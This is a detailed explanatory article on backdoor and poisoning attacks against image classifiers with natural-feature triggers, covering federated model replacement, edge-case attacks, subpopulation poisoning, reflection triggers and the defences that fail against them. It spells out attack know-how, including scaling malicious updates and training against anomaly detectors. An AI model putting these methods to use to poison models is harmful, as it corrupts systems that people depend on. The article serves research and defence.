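# Image classifier backdoors triggered by natural features

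## What a backdoor is and what makes its trigger natural

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule that an attacker causes the model to learn during training. When a picture contains a particular feature, the trigger, the model gives the answer the attacker chose, the target label. On other pictures it works normally. Much of the research on backdoors has used artificial triggers, such as a small pattern pasted into a corner. A natural-feature trigger is something that ordinary pictures already contain, such as a car of an unusual colour, a reflection on a window, two particular people in one photograph, or a pair of jeans. A person who looks through the pictures sees nothing odd, and often an unedited picture can set off the backdoor.

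### How a few bad examples plant a backdoor

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its output depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training uses pictures with labels such as "dog" or "truck". For each picture, the training program computes the error between the model's output and the label (the loss) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many passes, the weights reflect whatever regularities in the pixels predict the labels, whether or not a person would accept them as a basis for classification.

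Suppose a company trains a classifier for ten kinds of animals and vehicles on 50,000 photographs. An attacker takes 500 pictures of cats, trucks and frogs, stamps a small white square in the corner of each and changes their labels to "dog". The square is the only thing those 500 pictures have in common, so the model can reduce its error on them by learning to associate the square with "dog". This barely affects its accuracy on the other pictures, because none of them has the square. The finished model still recognises a cat in an ordinary photograph, but labels the same cat "dog" when the square is in the corner.

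*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that this works, and pictured a backdoored model as an ordinary classifier beside a trigger detector that can overrule it. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the customer fixes the model's architecture, so the poisoned examples have to produce both functions in one set of weights. In models of handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed dedicated to recognising the trigger. They ran 90 attacks with a single bright pixel as the trigger, one for each ordered pair of digits, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Testing such a model on held-out pictures does not reveal the backdoor, because those pictures do not contain the trigger.

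A natural feature, such as a green car, can replace the white square as the trigger. The attacker finds the green cars already in the collection and relabels them "dog". There is no stamp to discover, and any green car that later passes the camera can activate the backdoor. Gu and colleagues had verified that the bottom right corner of the clean digits was always dark, so their trigger could not appear by chance. Nobody can ensure that green cars are absent from harmless pictures. A backdoor with a natural-feature trigger may therefore fire on a harmless picture that happens to contain the feature, which is called accidental activation.

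### Measuring an attack

The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has changed or relabelled. In the example, it is 500 of 50,000, or 1%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test pictures. If the poisoned model gets 9,200 of 10,000 right, its clean accuracy is 92%, which a defender would compare with the accuracy of a model trained on unpoisoned data, say 92.5%. The attack success rate is the share of test pictures containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target label. If the attacker stamps the square on the 9,000 test pictures that show no dog and the model labels 8,820 of them "dog", the rate is 98%.

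A poison rate is hard to interpret without knowing which pictures it is a share of. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, study an attack that changes 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels, or 3%, in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures with 5,000 training examples in each of ten classes. When the aim was to make the classifier label dogs as cats, 1,416 of the changed labels were on dog pictures, about 28% of that class. *Narcissus* (2022) reports its rate both ways, as 0.5% of the target class and 0.05% of the training set. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, calculate the rate only over pictures outside the target class, so with ten equal classes their 0.5% is 0.45% of the whole training set.

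Success rates should also be compared with those of a model that has no backdoor. A model that Dey and Islam trained on correct labels still classified 6.1% of the dogs with the trigger as cats, because small pictures of dogs and cats look alike. For trucks and deer, the figure was 0.1%. The success rate also depends on which test pictures are included. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, averages over the entire test set, including the target class. With ten classes of equal size, an accurate model with no backdoor would then score close to 10%, because it labels pictures from the target class correctly. Xu and colleagues leave out the target class, which is the better practice.

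*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) defines a "natural" success rate, for pictures that already have the trigger feature, and a "manual" one, for pictures that the attacker has edited to add it. Reporting a single figure can leave it unclear which rate was measured.

### What the attacker changes, and when

Attacks differ in what they alter during training. The stamped-square attack alters both images and labels. Clean-label poisoning alters training images but leaves their labels correct. For example, *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) blends reflections into pictures of the target class, so an inspector finds no mislabelled examples. Label-only poisoning, used in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023), changes some labels and leaves every training picture as it was. Papers also call this a clean-image attack, which is easy to confuse with "clean-label"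 but means the opposite.

Backdoors also differ in whether the attacker must do anything once the model is in use. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) defines X as the set of ordinary inputs and X\* as the set of inputs that activate the backdoor. When the trigger is a pixel pattern or a physical object, the attacker applies a transformation μ that turns an ordinary input x into μ(x), and X\* does not overlap X. For what the paper calls a semantic backdoor, X\* lies inside X, so some unmodified inputs already contain the trigger.

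They add that X\* must then be a small part of X. The ordinary task requires the label "car" for a green car and the backdoor requires a different label, so the model cannot satisfy both. A common feature would therefore lower clean accuracy, which is why their example for images is a rare car colour.

Whether an attacker alters images for training is independent of whether they alter images when the model is used. Jha and colleagues alter no training images, but their attacker must still apply a pattern to each test image. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack, the attacker can create altered inputs for training and then leave all later inputs untouched. The word "clean" in an attack's name therefore refers only to the training data, and the attack may still require altered test images.

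Physical objects have been placed on both sides of this division. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov group them with pixel patterns because someone has to apply them. Two years earlier, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) called a backdoor semantic if it works on an unmodified digital image, whether the trigger is a car colour that occurs unaided or a special hat that only the attacker owns. It is clearer to separate pixel patterns, physical objects that someone has to add, and features that occur unaided.

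In the first, the attacker changes neither the image nor the scene. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants cars to classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign. The attacker has no access to the cars' cameras and, without a backdoor, would have to alter hundreds of billboards. A backdoor in the model causes every car that uses it to misclassify the advertisement, with no further action by the attacker.

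Placing an object in the scene takes more effort but still requires no computer access. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) give the example of a plant set down beside a coffee cup in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*. Editing the image file is the most demanding, because the attacker must either submit the picture or intercept it between the camera and the model. Both methods are inference-time modification, meaning any change the attacker makes to the scene or the image file when the finished model is used.

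One trigger can belong to more than one case. Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign model on pictures with a yellow square pasted in digitally, then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office. The model classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Some researchers dispute whether an attack that needs no edit to the image is a backdoor at all. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Clean-Image Backdoor*, use a combination of objects as the trigger, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light in the same picture. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* objects that this is not a traditional backdoor, since the attacker has to wait for pictures that happen to contain all three. Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that an attacker can create such a picture. The objection is strong when the attacker has a finished photograph and wants to change it imperceptibly,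 but much weaker when the attacker can go out and take a new one.

### Who could plant one

The possible attackers differ a good deal in what they control.

- A data contributor supplies pictures, and sometimes their labels, to a collection that somebody else trains on. The contributor has no say in the training. Nor does this route exist where the owner gathers all the pictures with secure cameras, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out.
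- An annotator supplies labels only. Chen and colleagues assume one who cannot write to the image files, does not know the model's structure and has no influence on the training procedure. Jha and colleagues have in mind anonymous workers on crowdsourcing platforms, who could collude, and also a corrupted "teacher" model whose predictions serve as labels for a new one.
- A participant in shared training has far more power over a smaller part of the process. In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own private data and a server averages the results. In the setting that Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe, a compromised device controls its local data, its training settings and the weights it sends back, and can change tactics from round to round. It does not control the averaging or the honest participants.
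- A model supplier, or a firm that trains models for customers, can do nearly anything, including setting the weights by hand. Gu and colleagues note two limits: the model must have the architecture the customer asked for, and it must pass an accuracy test on data the supplier has not seen.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe another kind of attacker, a code contributor who slips a few lines into the part of a training program that computes the loss. This attacker never sees the data or the resulting model.

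An attacker's role limits which triggers they can use. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, study backdoors made by adding pictures of an unrelated class to the training data with the target label. They think it would be hard to get such pictures into the training data just by publishing poisoned data, so they assume that the attacker is the model's creator. An annotator who can change only the labels has to use features that the pictures already contain.

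### Loose uses of "semantic" and "natural"

Neither "natural" nor "semantic" has a settled meaning in this literature. In the strict sense, a semantic trigger is a natural-feature trigger that forms part of what the picture shows: an object, an attribute or a combination. A reflection is natural but not semantic, since it is an optical effect laid over the subject. Abbasi and colleagues use "semantic" for natural attributes and accessories, and include stickers if they look plausible. Berta and colleagues apply it to the whole classes they add, which need not share any one feature that a person could identify. Chen (2024), *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature*, uses the word most loosely, for an imperceptible change to the pixels computed from a network's internal features. No ordinary photograph contains such a change, so it is not a natural-feature trigger.

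The word "natural" also doesn't reliably indicate how a trigger is made. Liu and colleagues use it for a trigger that imitates a natural phenomenon, even though software blends it in. *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024) embeds its trigger in the latent code, the list of numbers from which an image generator builds a picture. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* uses photographs from cloudy days to explain its idea, but its actual trigger is a weighted sum of pixel values in the bottom right corner. Xu and colleagues write about naturally occurring features, but they pass each test picture through a generator that rewrites it.

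Some authors use "backdoor" even when no attacker has interfered with training. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) uses "natural backdoor" for a weakness in a model that nobody poisoned, such as an ordinary network being misled by a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that planted triggers differ little from naturally occurring ones. It compares hats added to correctly labelled training pictures with a tennis ball that affects a model's predictions although nobody altered its training data.

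The experiments are therefore better classified by what an attacker has to do than by their titles. The table sorts the main ones that way and includes BadNets for comparison.

| Experiment | Trigger | Changed in training | Needed when the model is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Stamped pattern or sticker | Images and labels | Edited file or placed object |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Car colour or stripes | One participant's labels and submitted weights | Nothing |
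| Liu and colleagues | Reflection | Images | Edited file |
| Composite attack | Two familiar objects or people together | Images and labels | Nothing if both are present; otherwise a staged scene or edited file |
| Wenger and colleagues | Everyday object in existing photographs | Labels | Nothing if the object is present; otherwise a placed object |
| Chen and colleagues | Set of object classes | Labels | Nothing if all are present; otherwise a staged scene |
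| Jha and colleagues | Added pixel pattern | Labels | Edited file |
| *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* | Score computed from corner pixels | Labels | Nothing if the score is high enough; otherwise a slight edit |
| Xu and colleagues | Feature found by a generator | Labels | File rewritten by the generator |
| *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, hats | Hat | Images | Hat in the picture |
| *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, tennis ball | Tennis ball | Nothing | Ball in the picture |
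| Berta and colleagues | Any picture from an unrelated class | New images under the target label | Nothing |

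## Rare attributes as triggers

In CIFAR-10, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found 30 pictures of green cars, 21 of cars with racing stripes and 12 of cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes. They used each attribute as a trigger, with "bird" as the target label.

### How one participant installs the backdoor

The experiment used federated learning with 100 participants. In each round, the server sent the current shared model to ten randomly chosen participants and averaged the changes from their private training.

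Relabelling some private pictures achieves little in this setting. Averaging cancels most of what any one participant contributes, and later rounds soon erase the rest. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore had the attacker alter the submitted weights as well, a method they call model replacement. Let G be the weights of the shared model, Lᵢ the weights that participant i sends back, n the total number of participants and η a server setting that controls how far each round moves the model. The server computes

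G_new = G + (η/n) × Σ(Lᵢ − G)

The attacker first trains a model X that contains the backdoor and does the ordinary task well. The attacker then submits G + (n/η)(X − G), which multiplies the change X − G by n/η. The server's averaging divides the change by the same factor, so the new shared model is approximately X. Honest participants' changes have little effect on this result once training is nearly finished, because by then they mostly cancel out.

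With 100 participants and η = 1, the factor is 100. Suppose one weight is 0.50 and must be 0.53 for the backdoor to work. Submitting 0.53 would move the shared weight by only 0.0003, so the attacker submits 3.50, which moves it by the full 0.03.

To train X, the attacker used 640 ordinary pictures and all but three of the pictures with the attribute, which left 27 green cars, 18 striped cars or 9 striped walls. Each batch of 64 contained 20 trigger pictures, to which the attacker added random noise so that the model would not memorise their pixels. The researchers tested the backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the three held-back pictures.

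After a single malicious update, the shared model labelled almost 100% of these test pictures "bird", with no loss of accuracy on its ordinary task. Relabelling without scaling the update did not introduce the backdoor in one round. Over repeated rounds, an attacker who controlled 1% of the participants and used model replacement did as well as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned data.

Over the remaining 95 rounds, the success rate dropped soon after the attack, recovered, and then gradually declined. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's low learning rate, which leaves X so close to the old model that most of the models around it lack the backdoor. They do not report how many rounds the car backdoors lasted. Their figure of "more than 20 rounds" comes from a text experiment, in which a keyboard model completed "like driving" with "Jeep".

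The striped wall worked better than the green cars, although the attacker had only a third as many pictures of it. The proposed explanation is that green cars look more like the honest participants' pictures, so honest training overwrites that backdoor sooner. This hypothesis is plausible, but it is based on a handful of attributes. The test is also limited because its 1,000 images are all versions of the same three photographs.

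### Why rarity helps

An invented example shows what the attacker gains from a rare attribute. Suppose a training set of 50,000 pictures includes 5,000 cars, of which 30 are green and 1,000 are silver. The test set has 10,000 pictures, including 1,000 cars with the same mix of colours.

| Trigger | Cars relabelled "bird" | Cars still labelled "car" | Test pictures lost if the model learns the rule |
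|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 27 | 3 | 6 |
| Silver | 27 | 973 | 200 |
| Silver | 900 | 100 | 200 |

The rule "green cars are birds" fits the 27 falsely labelled training pictures and gets three others wrong, so training favours it. A model that learns the rule misclassifies six test pictures, which lowers clean accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, a drop nobody would notice. If the 27 false labels were on silver cars instead, the equivalent rule would fit 27 pictures and get 973 wrong. The model might still memorise the 27 pictures individually, but that would not make it misclassify a new silver car. An attacker could make the false labels outnumber the true ones by relabelling 900 silver cars, but that is 18% of the car class, and the model would lose two percentage points of clean accuracy.

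The attribute's rarity in the training data is what matters, and researchers can control it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 so that only the attacker had pictures with the trigger. They say the attack still succeeds when honest participants hold similar pictures, but that its effect on the shared model fades faster.

### Edge cases

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) based the attack in *Attack of the Tails* on this idea. They call an input an "edge case" if a model would normally classify it correctly but it is rare in the training and test data, or missing from them. Formally, a set of labelled examples is a p-edge-case set if every input in it has probability at most p under the data distribution, for some small p > 0. The labels can be anything. They exclude p = 0 because inputs from outside the distribution are easier to detect. The unrelated classes that Berta and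 colleagues use as backdoors are closer to that excluded case.

Their main image example is a plane in Southwest Airlines colours, which CIFAR-10 does not contain. They downloaded 245 photographs of such planes, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels and set 49 aside for testing. Adding rotated copies gave them 784 training and 196 test pictures, all labelled "truck". In two other image experiments, they labelled handwritten sevens from old Swedish church records as ones, and gave pictures of people in traditional Cretan costume an arbitrary label from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

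The researchers chose these examples by hand, but they also offer a way to check whether a candidate is rare enough. The attacker passes ordinary pictures through a trained network and records the outputs of its second-to-last layer. The attacker then fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions with one component per class, to estimate how densely ordinary data fill each region of that output space. Candidates that fall in sparse regions are rare enough to use. The Swedish digits had a far lower density than the standard MNIST digits. The procedure only ranks pictures the attacker already has, so someone must still come up with the candidates.

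Wang and colleagues tried three versions of the attack. In the weakest, the attacker controls only the local training data. In the second, the attacker also controls training, and repeatedly pulls the weights back to within a set distance of the shared model so that the update does not look unusual. The third adds the scaling step of model replacement. Across five image and text tasks, the attacks worked when 0.5% to 1% of participants were malicious.

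The weakest version of the attack is the most important here because earlier work had found data poisoning ineffective against federated learning. Wang and colleagues attribute those failures to attackers using too few backdoor examples, and they recommend that edge cases make up more than half of the attacker's data. Their attacker also took part in training repeatedly, though even one who participated rarely could install the backdoor gradually if training ran long enough.

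They tested the role of rarity directly by giving some of the edge-case pictures, correctly labelled, to honest participants. The attacker held all, half or a tenth of these pictures. In all five tasks the attack weakened as the honest share grew, though it was still fairly strong with an even split. This is better evidence than the comparison of green cars with striped walls, but the test varies two things at once, because giving honest participants more pictures leaves the attacker fewer to train on.

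### The theoretical claim

The paper also proves that if small changes to certain edge-case inputs can fool a network, then a small change to its weights can plant a backdoor for those inputs. The proof changes the weights of one layer so that its output stays the same on every ordinary example. On each edge case, the layer instead produces the output that the old weights would have given for the altered, misclassified version of the picture, so the later layers misclassify the original picture too.

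These conditions are linear equations in the change to the weights. They have a solution if the examples' activations at that layer, the numbers that reach it from the layer before, are linearly independent. The smallest solution satisfies

‖W′ − W‖ ≤ ε√m / ρ

where W and W′ are the old and new weights of the layer, ε bounds the change to each input that would fool the network, m is the number of edge cases and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of activations. A small ρ means that some examples are almost combinations of others. The theorem also gives a lower bound, which grows as an edge case and an ordinary example come to have similar activations. A backdoor for something that resembles ordinary data therefore requires a larger change to the weights, which fits the argument from rarity.

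Independence is a demanding condition because a layer can satisfy it only if its input has at least as many dimensions as there are examples. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether poisoned training will find them.

Two further results concern detecting backdoors. Deciding whether a network agrees everywhere with a given correct labelling function is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Wang and colleagues also construct a pair of functions that differ only in a region of exponentially small volume, which a gradient-guided search would almost certainly miss. Both are worst-case results, so neither rules out a detector that works on most backdoors people actually plant. The second also assumes that inputs are spread uniformly over a cube, which photographs are not.

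### What a server can filter out

A scaled update is about 100 times too large, so the obvious defence is to look for outliers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give two reasons to doubt it. Some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update, so the server has no individual submissions to inspect. Where it can inspect them, the attacker can train against the detector by minimising

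α × (classification loss) + (1 − α) × (anomaly score)

where α sets the balance between accuracy and concealment. Honest submissions also vary widely. In a CIFAR-10 run that began with a shared model at 91% accuracy, 28 of the 100 participants at least once returned a model that scored 10%, no better than guessing. A server that rejected every poor model would lose much of its honest data.

Wang and colleagues tested five defences, including limits on the size of each update, added noise, and Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Krum and its variant Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates, stopped the attacker who controlled only data. An attacker who controlled the training and tuned the distance limit got past all five defences. Krum sometimes helped the attacker, because it could discard the honest updates and keep the malicious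 one.

Krum also rejected honest participants with unusual data. When ten honest participants held correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, Krum never selected their updates. In another run, one honest participant had 588 extra pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum rejected this participant's updates as well as the attacker's, and the shared model classified WOW planes poorly. Such participants hold the correctly labelled examples that would counteract a false label, so a filter like Krum can remove that correction along with the attack.

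Later researchers have reused these test cases, and at least one paper also kept their favourable conditions. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) reuses the striped walls and the Southwest planes, and removes the striped-wall cars from the honest participants' data and the ordinary test set so that the trigger is unique to the attacker. *TASER* (2026), which proposes a defence for drone swarms, includes edge-case attacks on CIFAR-10 and handwritten characters in a simulation with 200 participants and 100 rounds.

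Results from different papers are hard to compare because their experimental setups differ. In *BackFed*, a benchmark for federated backdoors, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note that the attacker participates in one round in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, but at regular intervals in Wang and colleagues'. Papers also differ on whether malicious participants share one poisoned dataset, which Dao and colleagues found to have a large effect on how well an attack works and how long it lasts. Their protocol gives each malicious participant separate data, and follows 300 rounds of attack with 300 rounds of honest training to measure durability.

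Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) tested natural-looking triggers against newer defences in *Beyond Corner Patches*. They used image-editing software to add sunglasses to faces in a hair-colour task and a small blue symbol above stop signs in a traffic-sign task. The malicious participants also trained the network to increase the distance between its internal representations of the edited and unedited versions of a picture, while keeping its weights near those of the shared model. The attack achieved high success rates with little loss of clean accuracy under five aggregation rules, including Multi-Krum and two recent filters, FLAME and FilterFL. The attacker typically controlled 10% to 20% of participants, making it stronger than in the earlier experiments. The test pictures were also edited, so the result does not establish that real sunglasses would work.

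### Harming a group without a trigger

If the trigger is an attribute of the subject, the attacker may not need a trigger at all. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) describe an attack without one in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. The attacker picks a group of similar examples and tries to make the classifier unreliable on that group without affecting how it classifies other examples. Any wrong answer counts as success, whereas a backdoor has to produce the target label.

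The researchers choose groups either by using annotations, such as age and race, or by passing images through a trained network and clustering its internal representations into, say, 100 groups. The attacker then adds more examples from the chosen group to the training data, all with the same wrong label. The researchers measure target damage (the rise in error on unseen members of the group) and collateral damage (the rise in error on everything else).

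On CIFAR-10, with 25,000 clean training images, adding 126 examples raised the error on one cluster by 74 percentage points. When the attacker added as many false examples as a cluster had members, error rose by an average of 61.6 points on the five worst-hit clusters and by about 1.3 points on images outside the targeted cluster. These were the most successful attacks among 100 clusters, so the effect on a typical cluster would be smaller. The attacker also formed the clusters using the same type of network as the victim's. When the attacker used a different type, error rose by only about 16 points.

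Groups that a person can name were harder to attack than clusters formed by the network. In a task of classifying faces by gender, attacks on groups defined by age and race lowered accuracy by an average of 19.2 points in the five worst-hit groups, compared with 33.5 points for clusters. Accuracy fell by 40 points, from 100% to 60%, for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60, and by 15.2 points for white people aged 30 to 45. An attacker who targets a chosen attribute, such as green cars, may therefore have a harder task than one who targets a group the network already forms.

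Jagielski and colleagues treat the green-car attack as an early case of their own method. They are not quite right to object that it was never tested on held-out green cars, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues held back three pictures per attribute. But three is too few to settle whether the model learned the attribute in general.

They also prove a limit on defence. If the data consist of k distinct groups and a learner decides each group's label from that group alone, an attacker who adds at most n/k examples to a training set of n can change the result with probability above one half. When a group has as many false labels as true ones, the learner has no basis for preferring the true ones. Real networks do not fit the assumption exactly, since no group's accuracy fell to zero even with two false examples for every member of the group. The theorem covers only automatic defences, so a carefully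 checked validation set that includes the group could still expose the attack.

The defences tested gave inconsistent results. TRIM, which discards the training examples with the highest loss, cut the damage to one group of faces from 48 points to zero but raised it for another from 24 to 26. Activation clustering, which looks for unusual groups in the network's internal activity, found every poisoned face, but it also discarded 25.7% of the training set and only reduced the damage from 22.2 to 18.8 points.

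### Filters and facial expressions

People can change some attributes of their faces at will. *FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) tested two kinds of facial trigger: filters from the phone app FaceApp, which edit the image file, and real expressions in unedited photographs. The experiments on the two kinds used different datasets, networks and attacks, so the figures below do not show which kind works better.

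| Trigger | Success, lower poison rate | Success, higher poison rate | Clean accuracy, higher poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old-age filter | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Young-age filter | 67% | 95% | 93% |
| Make-up filter | 58% | 68% | 93% |
| Smile filter | 82% | 89% | 90% |
| Real smile | 70% | 90% | 94% |
| Arched eyebrows | 40% | 70% | 86% |
| Narrowed eyes | 70% | 60% | 94% |
| Slightly open mouth | 30% | 80% | 96% |

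The filter experiments used ten celebrities, with roughly 250 to 550 pictures of each. The backdoor made the model mistake one particular person for another when that person's picture was filtered. The poison rates were 10% and 15%, but it is unclear from the paper's definition what these are percentages of. The filters changed 78% to 88% of the image, yet the results look like ordinary social-media pictures. An attacker could use such a filter on a profile photograph but not in front of a live camera.

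With the facial expression triggers, the classifier was meant to identify anyone who smiled as the target person. The poison rates were 33% and 50%, which appear to be shares of the target class, with 10 or 20 smiling pictures alongside about 20 genuine ones. Twenty pictures would be 8% or 9% of the whole training set. The test used only ten pictures with the trigger, so the 90% success rate for a real smile means nine out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

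Smiles are common, but Sarkar and colleagues made them rare in their training data by using expressionless faces and including smiling ones only with the false label. In a dataset with ordinary smiling photographs, many correctly labelled smiles would counteract the falsely labelled ones. At a real passport gate, harmless travellers would also trigger the backdoor by smiling.

The small test also affects what Sarkar and colleagues conclude about defences. NNoculation, one of the defences, retrains the model on a mixture of clean and noisy pictures. It cut the attack success rate for the narrowed-eyes trigger from 60% or 70% to 20%, while clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 95%. They count this as a failure because the defence is supposed to bring the rate below 10%, which with ten test pictures means stopping every attack.

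## Reflections, shadows and weather as triggers

Reflections, shadows and changes in the light can appear in a photograph of any subject, whereas a car's colour or a person's smile is part of the subject itself. An attacker can use software to add these effects to as many pictures as the attack requires, without searching a collection for rare examples such as green cars. The best-known attack of this kind is Refool, the reflection backdoor of Liu and colleagues.

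### Imitating a reflection

A camera that photographs something through glass records two kinds of light: light from the subject behind the glass, and light that the glass reflects from objects on the camera's side. Liu and colleagues imitate this with the formula

x_adv = x + x_R ⊗ k

Here x is the original picture, x_R is the picture that supplies the reflection, and k is a small grid of weights called a kernel. The symbol ⊗ stands for convolution, which spreads each pixel of x_R over its neighbours in the proportions that k sets. Different kernels represent different optical conditions:

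- **Same focal plane.** If the subject and the reflected object are both in focus, k is a single number below one. The reflection is sharp but faint.
- **Out of focus.** If the camera focuses on the subject and the reflected object lies at another depth, k is a bell-shaped set of weights that blurs the reflection.
- **Thick glass.** The front and back surfaces of a thick pane each reflect the object. The kernel then has two peaks a few pixels apart, and the object appears twice, as a "ghost".

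Suppose a pixel in the original picture has a brightness of 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, and a lamp in the reflected picture has a brightness of 200 at the same place. With k = 0.2, the combined brightness is 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 140. With a thick-glass kernel of 0.2 and 0.1, the lamp adds 40 at one point and 20 at another a few pixels away.

For a given reflection and kernel, the formula adds the same values to every picture. In that respect, the trigger is more like a stamped pattern than a green car. The main difference from a stamped pattern is that the reflection covers the whole picture and looks like an ordinary photographic flaw.

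### Correct labels and the choice of reflections

To avoid labelling mistakes that an inspector could find, Refool poisons only pictures of the target class, so a stop sign with a reflection across it keeps the label "stop sign". But correct labels make the backdoor harder to plant. The model can recognise a stop sign by its shape and colour, so it has little reason to rely on the reflection. Later, the reflection has to outweigh the clearly visible features of some other sign. Many reflections are too weak for this, so Liu and colleagues choose theirs by trial. The supplement to their paper, *Reflection Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, gives the procedure:

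1. Draw m reflection pictures at random from a pool of candidates.
2. Add them to m training pictures and train a model on the result.
3. Score each reflection by how many validation pictures the model assigns to the target class once that reflection lies over them.
4. Give every untried candidate the median score, keep the m highest scorers, and repeat from step 2.

Giving untried candidates the median score in step 4 lets them replace reflections that scored below it. The attacker must train another model in each round. The attacker also needs the training set, or something close to it, and a separate set of images for scoring. Someone who contributes a few photographs to another person's dataset may have neither set.

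### Results on five datasets

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on German, Belgian and Chinese traffic signs (GTSRB, BelgiumTSC and CTSRD), celebrity faces (PubFig), and 12 ImageNet classes. They used the ResNet-34 network for every dataset and repeated the ImageNet test with DenseNet-121. The table compares the reflection trigger with the pasted patch used in BadNets.

| Dataset | Classes | Training pictures | Accuracy with no backdoor | Success, patch | Success, reflection |
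|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 13 | 4,772 | 87.4% | 24% | 92% |
| BelgiumTSC | 11 | 3,556 | 99.9% | 11% | 86% |
| CTSRD | 22 | 2,028 | 97.1% | 25% | 92% |
| PubFig | 60 | 5,181 | 91.3% | 43% | 81% |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet | 12 | 12,406 | 91.8% | 16% | 82% |
| ImageNet subset, DenseNet | 12 | 12,406 | 93.0% | 20% | 75% |

The exact success rates were 91.67% on GTSRB and 75.16% for DenseNet on ImageNet, the lowest of the six. Liu and colleagues report poisoning 3.16% of the GTSRB training set, or about 151 of 4,772 pictures, and also describe poisoning 20% of the target class. If those 151 pictures are 20% of the target class, the class contains about 750 pictures, roughly twice the average for this dataset. In a class of average size, 20% would be only 73 pictures, or 1.5% of the training set.

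The loss of clean accuracy depended on the target class. For the class in the main GTSRB result, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 86.3%. The supplement repeats the attack with four other target classes, with success rates between 88% and 92%. For two of them, clean accuracy fell to 81.8% and 81.3%, a loss of about six percentage points. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect would probably notice a loss that large, so the main result shows the attack where it is least noticeable.

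### The weak baseline

The patch's 24% on GTSRB is surprisingly low for an attack that usually works well. The supplement does not explain the result or describe how Liu and colleagues ran BadNets. It describes only two baseline attacks, both of which keep labels correct. One adds small perturbations computed to confuse a classifier, and the other adds faint stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave.

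They may have left the labels correct for BadNets too. If a stop sign with a patch is still labeled "stop sign", the model can learn almost nothing from the patch that it cannot learn from the sign. In *FRBAT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran BadNets in the usual way, changing the labels and poisoning 5% of the whole training set. It succeeded 88% to 94% of the time on GTSRB, depending on the network, and averaged 71% on Belgian signs and 88% on Chinese ones. The two papers used different networks and selected pictures differently, so their numbers are not strictly comparable, but the gap between their BadNets results is too wide to support the conclusion that a reflection is a stronger trigger than a patch.

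The two attacks designed for correct labels make a fairer comparison. Outside GTSRB, they succeeded between 46% and 79% of the time. The reflection attack succeeded more often than either on every dataset, by about three percentage points on PubFig and more than 25 on Chinese signs. It also altered the pictures less. Over 500 pictures of Chinese signs, the mean squared change per pixel was 75 for reflections, 202 for stripes and 274 for the computed perturbations.

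In a later experiment with changed labels, *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) compared reflections with a patch, and neither trigger was consistently better. The researchers gave a network a picture of a handwritten digit and a second number, and trained it to output their sum or product. They poisoned 10% of the training set. In the addition task, reflections succeeded 88% to 89% of the time and the patch almost always. In multiplication, reflections succeeded 89% to 93% of the time, while the patch averaged between 60% and nearly 100%, varying enough to suggest that it failed outright in some of the five runs.

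Corallo and colleagues also tested a system in which the network only reads the digit and a fixed program does the arithmetic, so the reflection could change the answer only by making the network misread the digit. When the task was multiplication, an attack with 0 as its target succeeded 91% of the time, because a digit misread as 0 makes any product 0. An attack aimed at 13 never succeeded, because no two digits have a product of 13. When the task was addition, success stayed below 10%, because a misread digit produces a given sum for at most one value of the second number. This protection comes from the structure of the task, so an ordinary image classifier, which can give any label to any picture, does not have it.

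### From software to real glass

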